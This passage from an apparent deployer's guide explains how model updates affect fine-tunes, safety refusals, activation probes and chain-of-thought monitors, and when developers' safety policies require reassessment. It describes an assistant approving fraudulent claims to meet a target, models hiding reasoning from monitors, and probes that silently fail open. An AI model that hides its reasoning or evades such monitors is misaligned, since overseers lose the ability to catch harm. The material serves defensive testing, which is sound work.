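If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.48 in the new base model, the method adds the same 0.03 to get 0.51. The old and new base models must have the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart.

Lin and colleagues took the difference in weights between Meta's Llama 3.0 8B and its instruction-tuned version and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model. The last column shows Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1.

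| Test | New base | New base plus old difference | Meta's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |

The new model became able to follow instructions without any training, but it improved much less at competition mathematics and got slightly worse at general knowledge. Transferring language-specific fine-tunes gave similarly mixed results. Accuracy was 15.5 points higher than that of Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 in Turkish and 4.7 points higher in Malagasy, but 0.7 points lower in Sinhala, which the newer model already handled better.

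Lin and colleagues tested when transfer works by treating five successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, as separate releases and fine-tuning each on mathematics. Adding the fourth checkpoint's difference vector to the fifth checkpoint raised its GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the fifth directly. Adding the second checkpoint's vector instead cut the score to 17.3%. Transfer worked best between models that were close together, meaning that intermediate mixtures of their weights also performed well. A deployer can't judge closeness from version numbers, so it has to test the result.

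Even a bad transfer can be a useful starting point for further training. After that training, the fifth checkpoint with the second checkpoint's vector reached 78.7%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### When direct transfer fails

Many deployers use LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and stores the fine-tune in a small separate file called an *adapter*. For each weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices trained during fine-tuning. The adapter may load on an updated base model but still work badly.

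In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated an update by training Llama 3.1 8B on additional text, then combined the old adapter with the change in the base model. With both at full strength, accuracy was 35.6% on 20News, a test of sorting posts into 20 topics. Scaling the adapter by 1.9 and the base model's change by 0.6 raised accuracy to 77.2%.

ReLoRA searches for these two multipliers automatically, using 512 validation examples, and then trains the adapter further. It first keeps the adapter close to its starting point, then relaxes this constraint. On one language task, this training reached the required accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours for training from scratch.

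The search measures only task accuracy. Nearly doubling an adapter's strength might also strengthen any unwanted behaviour it contains, so a deployer can't assume that a repaired adapter is as safe as the original.

### When the architecture changes

An adapter cannot load if the new model has a different structure. Between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, for example, the layer count fell from 28 to 24, most of the attention layers changed type, and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

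Heirloom gets around this by using the old fine-tuned model as a teacher, a technique called *distillation*. In the main experiment, a phone had learned which of 15 tags a user would give a film. The transfer takes three steps:

1. The old model reads stored film descriptions and records a probability for each tag.
2. The phone unloads the old model and loads the new one.
3. It trains a new adapter until its probabilities match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

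The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the old model's probability for tag i and qᵢ is the new model's. The method doesn't need the user's original choices, and it works when the two models have different vocabularies because it compares tags rather than tokens.

Across three architecture changes and 19 users, average accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +1.9 points. Chen and colleagues also measured negative flips, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong. The rate was 13 to 15% for Heirloom and 15 to 21% for retraining on the user's real choices. In a separate update that kept the same architecture, copying the old adapter directly lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and produced 23% negative flips.

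Heirloom preserves the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, because it trains the new model to imitate the old one. Retraining corrected more of the old errors than Heirloom did. If the insurer's fine-tune wrongly approved certain fraudulent claims, a successor trained on its decisions would probably learn to approve them too. The insurer would have to remove known errors from those decisions before training the successor.

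For tasks such as writing headlines, the new model can be trained on the old model's text instead of its probabilities, although retraining on headlines written by people gave better results. The insurer could train on a hosted fine-tune's answers in this way if the provider's terms allow it and the insurer collects enough of them before the shutdown.

### How harmless training data can weaken safety

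In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ordinary sets of instructions and answers can weaken a model's safety training, even when the user has no harmful intent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies that found the same, and summarises possible explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, so that further training easily disturbs it.

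Newer work has found the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which harmless fine-tuning reduced refusals, and locates the worst damage in the middle and later layers of a model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that understand speech, using four harmless datasets for fine-tuning. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from under 10% before fine-tuning to as much as 87% afterwards.

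That is a worst case, because the researchers had chosen the harmless recordings that most resembled harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a similar result for text. In 2024, He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data in a model's internal state and found that training on them weakened safety. The damage therefore depends on which examples are chosen, and the insurer can't tell whether its claim letters are safe to train on by checking them for offensive content.

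*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing a fine-tuned model's safety by taking the *refusal direction*, a pattern in the base model's internal state linked to refusing, and writing it into the fine-tuned model's weights. This requires access to the weights, and the repaired model is a new model that needs testing.

### Testing the re-tuned model

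The provider tested the new base model for safety before the insurer trained it, and that training may have weakened the model's refusals. The results for the old fine-tune come from a model with different weights. Neither set of results can replace an evaluation of the re-tuned model with the system prompt, filters and tools that customers will use.

The insurer should run its 1,000 prompts on both the new base model and the re-tuned version, keeping everything else the same. If the base model approves 8 of the 300 fraudulent claims and the re-tuned version approves 25, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the failures. The insurer can then remove suspect training examples, add examples of correct refusals, or drop the fine-tune. If both approve 25, the fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause, and the insurer should check the system prompt or choose another base model.

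Testers need to search for new attacks on the re-tuned model as well as the base model. Fine-tuning may leave a model's answers to obvious harmful requests unchanged while making disguised requests more effective, and a search run only on the base model would miss this.

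## Revalidating monitors that read the model's internal state

The insurer's evidence that staff will notice harmful behaviour quickly comes from a trial of its monitor, which reads only text. If the insurer replaces its retired fine-tuned model with an open-weight model that runs on its own machines, it can also use activation probes.

Providers can use probes too. Google runs them on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were designed. A deployer that builds on a hosted model with such probes cannot test them directly, so it has to rely on the provider to recheck them whenever the weights change.

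### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called *activations*. To train a probe, a developer collects prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a weight for each number so that harmful prompts tend to score higher than harmless ones:

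score = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, rescaled so that no single number dominates; w is the list of weights; and b is a constant. The probe flags a prompt if its score reaches a threshold T.

Updating the language model's weights changes the activations z, but the probe's w, b and T stay the same. Suppose a model had only two activations, with w = (2, 1), b = −3 and T = 0. A harmless prompt with activations (0.5, 0.5) scores −1.5, so the probe doesn't flag it. If an update changed those activations to (1.5, 0.5), the same prompt would score 0.5 and the probe would flag it. A change to (1.5, −1.5) is larger, but the score would still be −1.5 because the effects of the two activation changes cancel out. So the size of the change in the activations doesn't show whether the probe still works.

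Setting the threshold means deciding which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. Almost all traffic is harmless, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate would affect many users.

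A probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activations it reads. The probes tested by Kramár and colleagues cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as having a language model read each prompt. Combining the two gave the lowest error rate, with the language model reading only the roughly 8% of prompts whose probe scores were uncertain, although the margins of error were wide.

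Probes can also fail when the inputs change. The simplest probe in that study missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks in very long ones. If the insurer's new model accepts longer documents and customers start uploading entire medical files, the added length alone may cause a probe that passed its tests on short messages to stop working.

### Which updates damage a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. There were four kinds of monitor:

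- harmful requests;
- high-stakes situations;
- personal information;
- requests that a model should refuse, mixed with harmless ones that sound similar.

The twelve updates included five kinds of quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, and seven kinds of fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. Duan tested each combination at six layers and with five versions of each probe. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

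| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA trained on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference probably arises because quantisation is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and apparently preserves most of the internal state too, while fine-tuning is not. Keeping the adapter in a separate file or merging it into the weights makes almost no difference, as expected, since the arithmetic is the same. The two middle rows are therefore nearly the same experiment and should not be counted as two independent results.

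The kind of monitor mattered as much as the kind of update.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before the update | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

The sevenfold difference in large drops is a problem for the insurer, which most needs a monitor for medical details. But the personal-information probes started with the lowest AUROC, so a smaller drop was enough to make them unusable. Two of the seven fine-tunes also trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may have disturbed the activations that these probes read. Retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage its monitor, though, since the refusal probes stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusals.

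Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tested the updated model. If a deployer could recheck only 30% of its probes, choosing them by these predictions would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large performance drops than simpler methods would. That could help a provider with hundreds of probes, but the insurer would have only a few and should test them all.

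### Repairing a probe without new labels

The updated models' activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. But training new probes requires labelled examples, which can be expensive, so Duan also tried *realignment*.

To realign a probe, the deployer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The probe then reads the converted activations:

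score = w · A(new activations) + b

Of 216 cells in this experiment, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. However, the standard for repair was lenient. A probe passed if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and returned to 0.71 would have counted as repaired.

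Realignment requires the old model's activations. A deployer that keeps the old weights after upgrading can generate these activations at any time.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUROC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update raised every score by 2, the prompts would keep their order and the AUROC would not change, but many more harmless prompts would reach the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how often this happens.

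They used 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the older model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. If the false-positive rate at least doubled, they said the probe *failed closed*, because it blocked harmless prompts it used to let through. If the rate fell by at least half, they said the probe *failed open*.

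Ten of the 18 probes failed closed and one failed open. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so by Duan's criteria all 18 probes were still sound.

The probe's false-positive rate rose most when Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version replaced its base version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. At the insurer's 10,000 conversations a day, false alarms would rise from about 100 a day to about 1,500, three times the number of claims its staff can process by hand.

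This probe also caught more of the harmful prompts after the update, 79% instead of 40%. But harmful prompts are rare, and if there were 100 of them among the 100,000 harmless ones, about one flag in 26 would have been correct before the update and one in 192 afterwards. Staff who find a real problem in one alert out of 192 will probably start dismissing alerts unread.

Failing open is more dangerous and harder to notice. When version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, the probe's false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, but the probe also caught just 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The insurer's staff would have seen fewer alerts and might well have concluded that the new model attracted fewer problems.

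The failures were concentrated among updates that turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Eight of nine cases failed in the group consisting mostly of these updates, compared with three of nine in the group of later updates, which were mostly to models already tuned for chat. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they warn against concluding that later updates are safer.

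The results also depend on the probe's design. In the second group, the main probes averaged the activations over the user's message. With probes that read only the last position, and in some cases a different layer, three of the nine results changed category. For the update from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1, the false-positive rate more than doubled with one design and fell by at least half with the other. A deployer therefore can't rely on a published result for the same update to predict which way its own probe will fail.

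Fine-tuning a model for safety can be especially disruptive to a probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on several datasets. After 25 training steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for a dataset of general instructions. After 100 steps on the safety data, it was about 10 times the target, so a short fine-tune may disrupt a probe more than a long one. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

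### The two-moment model

Most of these failures have a simple explanation. An update changes the average of the harmless prompts' scores and how widely they spread, and both changes affect how many scores reach the threshold. Shire and Kim describe this with a *two-moment model*, named after the mean and the standard deviation. It converts each old score x into a modelled new score:

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

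Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it.

A hypothetical example shows how an update could cause a rise as large as Mistral's. Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update raises the mean to 1.1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is (2.33 − 1.1)/1.2 = 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts reach it. The higher mean alone would raise the rate to 11%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 2.6%.

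For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the model before they had any scores. The model's estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 46 when they adjusted only the mean. It was less accurate on the 22 combinations in which the rate really changed, matching 17 of them. Because the model needs scores from the updated language model, it can be used to explain a failure but not to forecast one.

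As a quick check, the deployer can run its stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimate the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of their scores. In the first group of updates, this check identified 92% of the combinations in which the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 90% of the others. The criteria based on AUROC identified 2% of the combinations with such a change. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold did about as well as the check, identifying 94% and clearing 89%. Counting is also easier and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so the insurer may as well use it.

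### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the deployer can use the same stored prompts to set a new threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the deployer scores the prompts on the new model and sets the threshold at about the tenth-highest score. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic that the probe will monitor.

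A thousand prompts still leave considerable uncertainty about any one threshold. By a standard calculation, a threshold that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts could have a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. If it flags the same share of 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, so the insurer should store 5,000.

Re-setting the threshold uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show that the probe still detects harmful ones. If a probe scored prompts at random, the insurer could still set a threshold that flagged exactly 1% of the harmless prompts, but the probe would then catch only about 1% of the harmful ones. In the largest case above, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the threshold was re-set. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71% to 63%.

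The threshold also needs to be checked after realignment. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 cases, including their own fine-tunes. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 with the other. AUROC was fine in every case, so a deployer that judged the repair by AUROC would have missed the problem.

The insurer could combine these methods as follows:

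1. Before the update, store 5,000 harmless prompts from real traffic and about 400 labelled harmful ones, none of which it used to train the probe.
2. Score both sets on the new model with the old probe and threshold.
3. If the false-positive rate has moved, re-set the threshold.
4. Measure how many harmful prompts the probe catches at the threshold it will actually use. With 400 prompts, a detection rate of 40% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.
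5. If detection has fallen too far, realign or retrain the probe, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

For personal information and other narrow categories, the insurer needs separate harmful examples.

### Probes designed to be portable

Developers would have less need to retrain probes for each new model if probes could transfer between models. One approach is to train a probe on a base model and use it on every model later derived from it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) did this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

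The change in the probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on one test set and from −0.015 to +0.053 on another, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only effect, a 30-degree turn would preserve cos 30°, or 87%, of the probe's separation between the two groups. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98%, probably because some of the movement didn't affect the score, as in the example with two activations.

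The probes did raise more false alarms on the reasoning models, flagging 38 to 68% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 29 to 42% on the base models. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold without adjusting it to a target false-alarm rate, so these figures overstate what a careful deployer would see. They are still consistent with the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found.

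These results look much better than the large drops in Duan's study, perhaps partly because of the choice of layer. Duan averaged results over six fixed layers, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim concentrated on the layer where the probe had worked best before the update. The latter found larger falls in AUROC at other layers. A deployer would normally choose a good layer too, so Duan's failure rates are probably too pessimistic for a well-designed probe.

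A probe trained on a base model doesn't help when the next generation has a new base. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to solve this by describing each prompt through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*. They combined the activations from all layers into one long list and measured the angle between the list u for the new text and the list v for each anchor:

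angle = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. If a new model's activations differed from the old model's only by a rotation, the angles would not change. To use the probe on another model, a deployer only has to run the anchors through that model once, without labels.

The table gives average AUROC for detecting unsafe answers to prompts from two public datasets. The first two rows cover a group of six small models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The other rows are for probes from that group used to monitor models outside it.

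| Monitored model | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model that the probe was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another model in the group | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Ordinary probes performed no better than chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even though the two models' activations are the same size. Anchors clearly do better, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.575 is almost useless. The BeaverTails results for the last three models are also uncertain, because those models gave unsafe answers to only 1 to 5% of the prompts.

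Anchors seem more useful for updates to the same model. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals, ordinary probes lost an average of 5 to 10 percentage points of AUROC across layers, and anchored probes lost less. The insurer could use an anchored probe for some monitoring in the first days after a model change, while it labels enough examples to train a new probe. It would still have to set the anchored probe's threshold on the new model.

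### How far small-model results carry over

None of these experiments tested a frozen probe before and after an update to a leading commercial model. The largest model in the update studies had 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion.

Some evidence suggests that larger models remain easy to probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions, using new probes trained for each. In the OLMo 3 family, probes made fewer errors on the tuned models at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, probe error rates on the tuned models were 0.60 to 0.87 times those on the base models at all seven sizes. These results suggest that retraining a probe will usually work, but they don't show whether an old probe would still work after the model changes.

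Extrapolating can go wrong even for retrained probes. Formulas fitted to the base models overestimated the error rate for the tuned Qwen models in all 56 comparisons. Thresholds fail because the scores shift, which doesn't depend on a model being small, so a provider of a large model should expect the problem too. Results from small models can't establish how often thresholds will fail in a large model, or in which direction.

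### Monitors that read text

A monitor that reads only the customer's message gives the same result whichever model answers. The insurer can use it unchanged with a new model, as long as customers keep writing similar messages. But it may be less accurate. On prompts designed so that harmful and harmless ones contain the same alarming words, the best simple text classifier that Tsatsos tested had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On a second set of prompts the gap was smaller, and for one model it almost disappeared.

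A language model that monitors by reading the message can do much better than a simple classifier. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as accurate as the probe they chose but cost far more to run. Like the judges that grade evaluations, a language model used as a monitor has its own version and retirement date.

A monitor that reads the assistant's answers depends more on the model. The insurer can rerun its monitor trial with the new model's answers, including some in which testers deliberately made the assistant misbehave. The insurer should measure the false-alarm and detection rates at the threshold in use, as it would for a probe.

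### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor can read this text and may catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. If the insurer's assistant wrote that a claim looked fraudulent but that approving it would meet a target, the monitor could stop the payment. But this works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning, and models differ in how much they write down.

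In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (late 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues used a language model to score reasoning for *legibility* (whether a person can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Encouragingly, several leading models scored highly on difficult problems, but Emmons and colleagues caution that the method doesn't test models deliberately trying to evade a monitor.

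Scores like these also depend on how well the reader can follow the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can look coherent while skipping steps that only a strong model could fill in. If the insurer upgrades its assistant but keeps a small, cheap model as the monitor, the monitor may no longer follow the assistant's reasoning, even if the assistant is no less open about it.

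OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that in March 2026 reasoning models still had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide a plan from a monitor.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and safety researchers said that it did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A deployer that switched to such a model could therefore see better scores on its safety evaluations while its reasoning monitor became less effective.

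By November, OpenAI had concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

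The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar view from its own pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A provider's documents may help a deployer judge a particular model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability that includes tests of monitor evasion and an external evaluation by AISI.

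A reasoning monitor can thus run unchanged on a new model and still miss most of what it used to catch. The insurer can test for this by staging perhaps 200 cases in which the assistant has a reason to approve a fraudulent claim, and running them on both the old and new models. Whenever the assistant approves the claim, the insurer should record whether the written reasoning reveals why and whether the monitor raises an alarm. A drop in alarms is an improvement only if the assistant also approves fewer fraudulent claims.

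If the new model reveals too little, the insurer can rely more on a monitor that reads the assistant's actions. For example, a server check for several payments on the same claim would still work.

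## When AI developers and AI law require a new assessment

So far the insurer has decided for itself when to renew its evidence. AI developers' safety policies and the law can also require a new assessment, but the triggers differ, and few concern a deployer's product.

### Triggers in developers' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on extreme risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These policies don't cover ordinary harms such as wrongly paid claims, but they determine when a provider re-examines a model that the insurer may be using.

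Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires new assessments mainly at regular intervals. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and its riskiest internal ones. A new release doesn't require a new Risk Report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

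A Risk Report may describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a modestly better model just after that cutoff, the first Risk Report to cover it could come about seven months later. Until then, the model would have a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

Changing a safeguard doesn't trigger a new assessment under this policy. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the last Risk Report or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. If it loosened a filter in August, the insurer might not learn of the change until the following winter.

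OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on events to trigger a new assessment. It covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change means that earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. This last test is similar to the change impact analysis that safety engineers use.

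Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised this version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). This matters to deployers because fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

OpenAI's trigger led to a reassessment in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI uses that level for capabilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. After further tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached this level and needed stronger safeguards. The framework may soon change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising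 it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for regular tests of the company's most powerful models and of any model that may show an exceptional jump in capability. It sets no fixed interval between tests.

| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | New frontier models, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Exceptional jump over earlier models |
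| Compute | None | None | None |
| Elapsed time | Every three to six months | No fixed interval | "Regularly" |
| Changed safeguards | Reported later, without a new assessment | If the old safeguards report no longer applies | Update of the safety case |
| Changed deployment | Large-scale autonomous research inside the company | For example, fine-tuning access or release of the weights | Large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research |

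All three companies once used increases in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, to decide when new tests were due. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, required them whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, aimed for them at every sixfold increase. Anthropic used a fourfold increase combined with a time limit. In October 2024 it extended that limit from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also records that the company had missed the three-month deadline by three days.

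A trigger based on capability depends on the company's own judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

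### What developers retest for a small release

When an upgrade is small, developers usually rerun the safety tests that take less work and carry over their earlier conclusions from the rest. Anthropic's August 2025 system card addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 is an example. Anthropic decided that the model had neither a fourfold increase in effective compute nor six months of accumulated improvements over Opus 4, so its policy did not require a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. It kept the same level of safeguards and voluntarily ran a shorter set of capability tests. It also repeated its tests of harmful requests and of misuse of the model as an agent.

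OpenAI did much the same for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Its addendum to the GPT-5 system card gave new results on the standard tests for disallowed content, and added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI kept most of GPT-5's safeguards and continued to treat the model as highly capable in biology, which meant it did not have to prove that the model was less capable.

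Carrying over a cautious conclusion like that one is fairly safe. If a company already assumes a model is dangerous and protects it accordingly, a slightly more capable successor changes little. Carrying over a conclusion that a model is harmless, or that a safeguard works, is riskier because a small update could make it false.

Safety arguments can also carry over between models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focuses its analysis of misaligned behaviour on two models, Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", and gives the company's other models about a page. It argues, partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. Earlier models are relevant evidence when a company trains their successors in similar ways, but the studies of successive models found that some safety properties got worse between versions.

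The useful part of an addendum for the insurer is the list of tests the provider repeated. The insurer still needs to run its own fraud prompts, even if the provider describes the safeguards as "largely the same."

### Compute as a trigger

*Effective compute* multiplies the growth in computing power by the growth in the efficiency of training methods. In an example from Anthropic's policy, three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make nine times the effective compute. If that were one year's growth, a trigger set at a fourfold increase would make a new assessment due about every seven and a half months. If the company stopped adding computing power but its methods kept improving at the same rate, a new assessment would be due about every 15 months under that trigger, and never under one that counted only computing power.

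Recent models have come close to that last situation. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most recent gains in capability had come from algorithmic progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

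Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use *pretraining loss* instead. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that each laboratory commit not to go below certain levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

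Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

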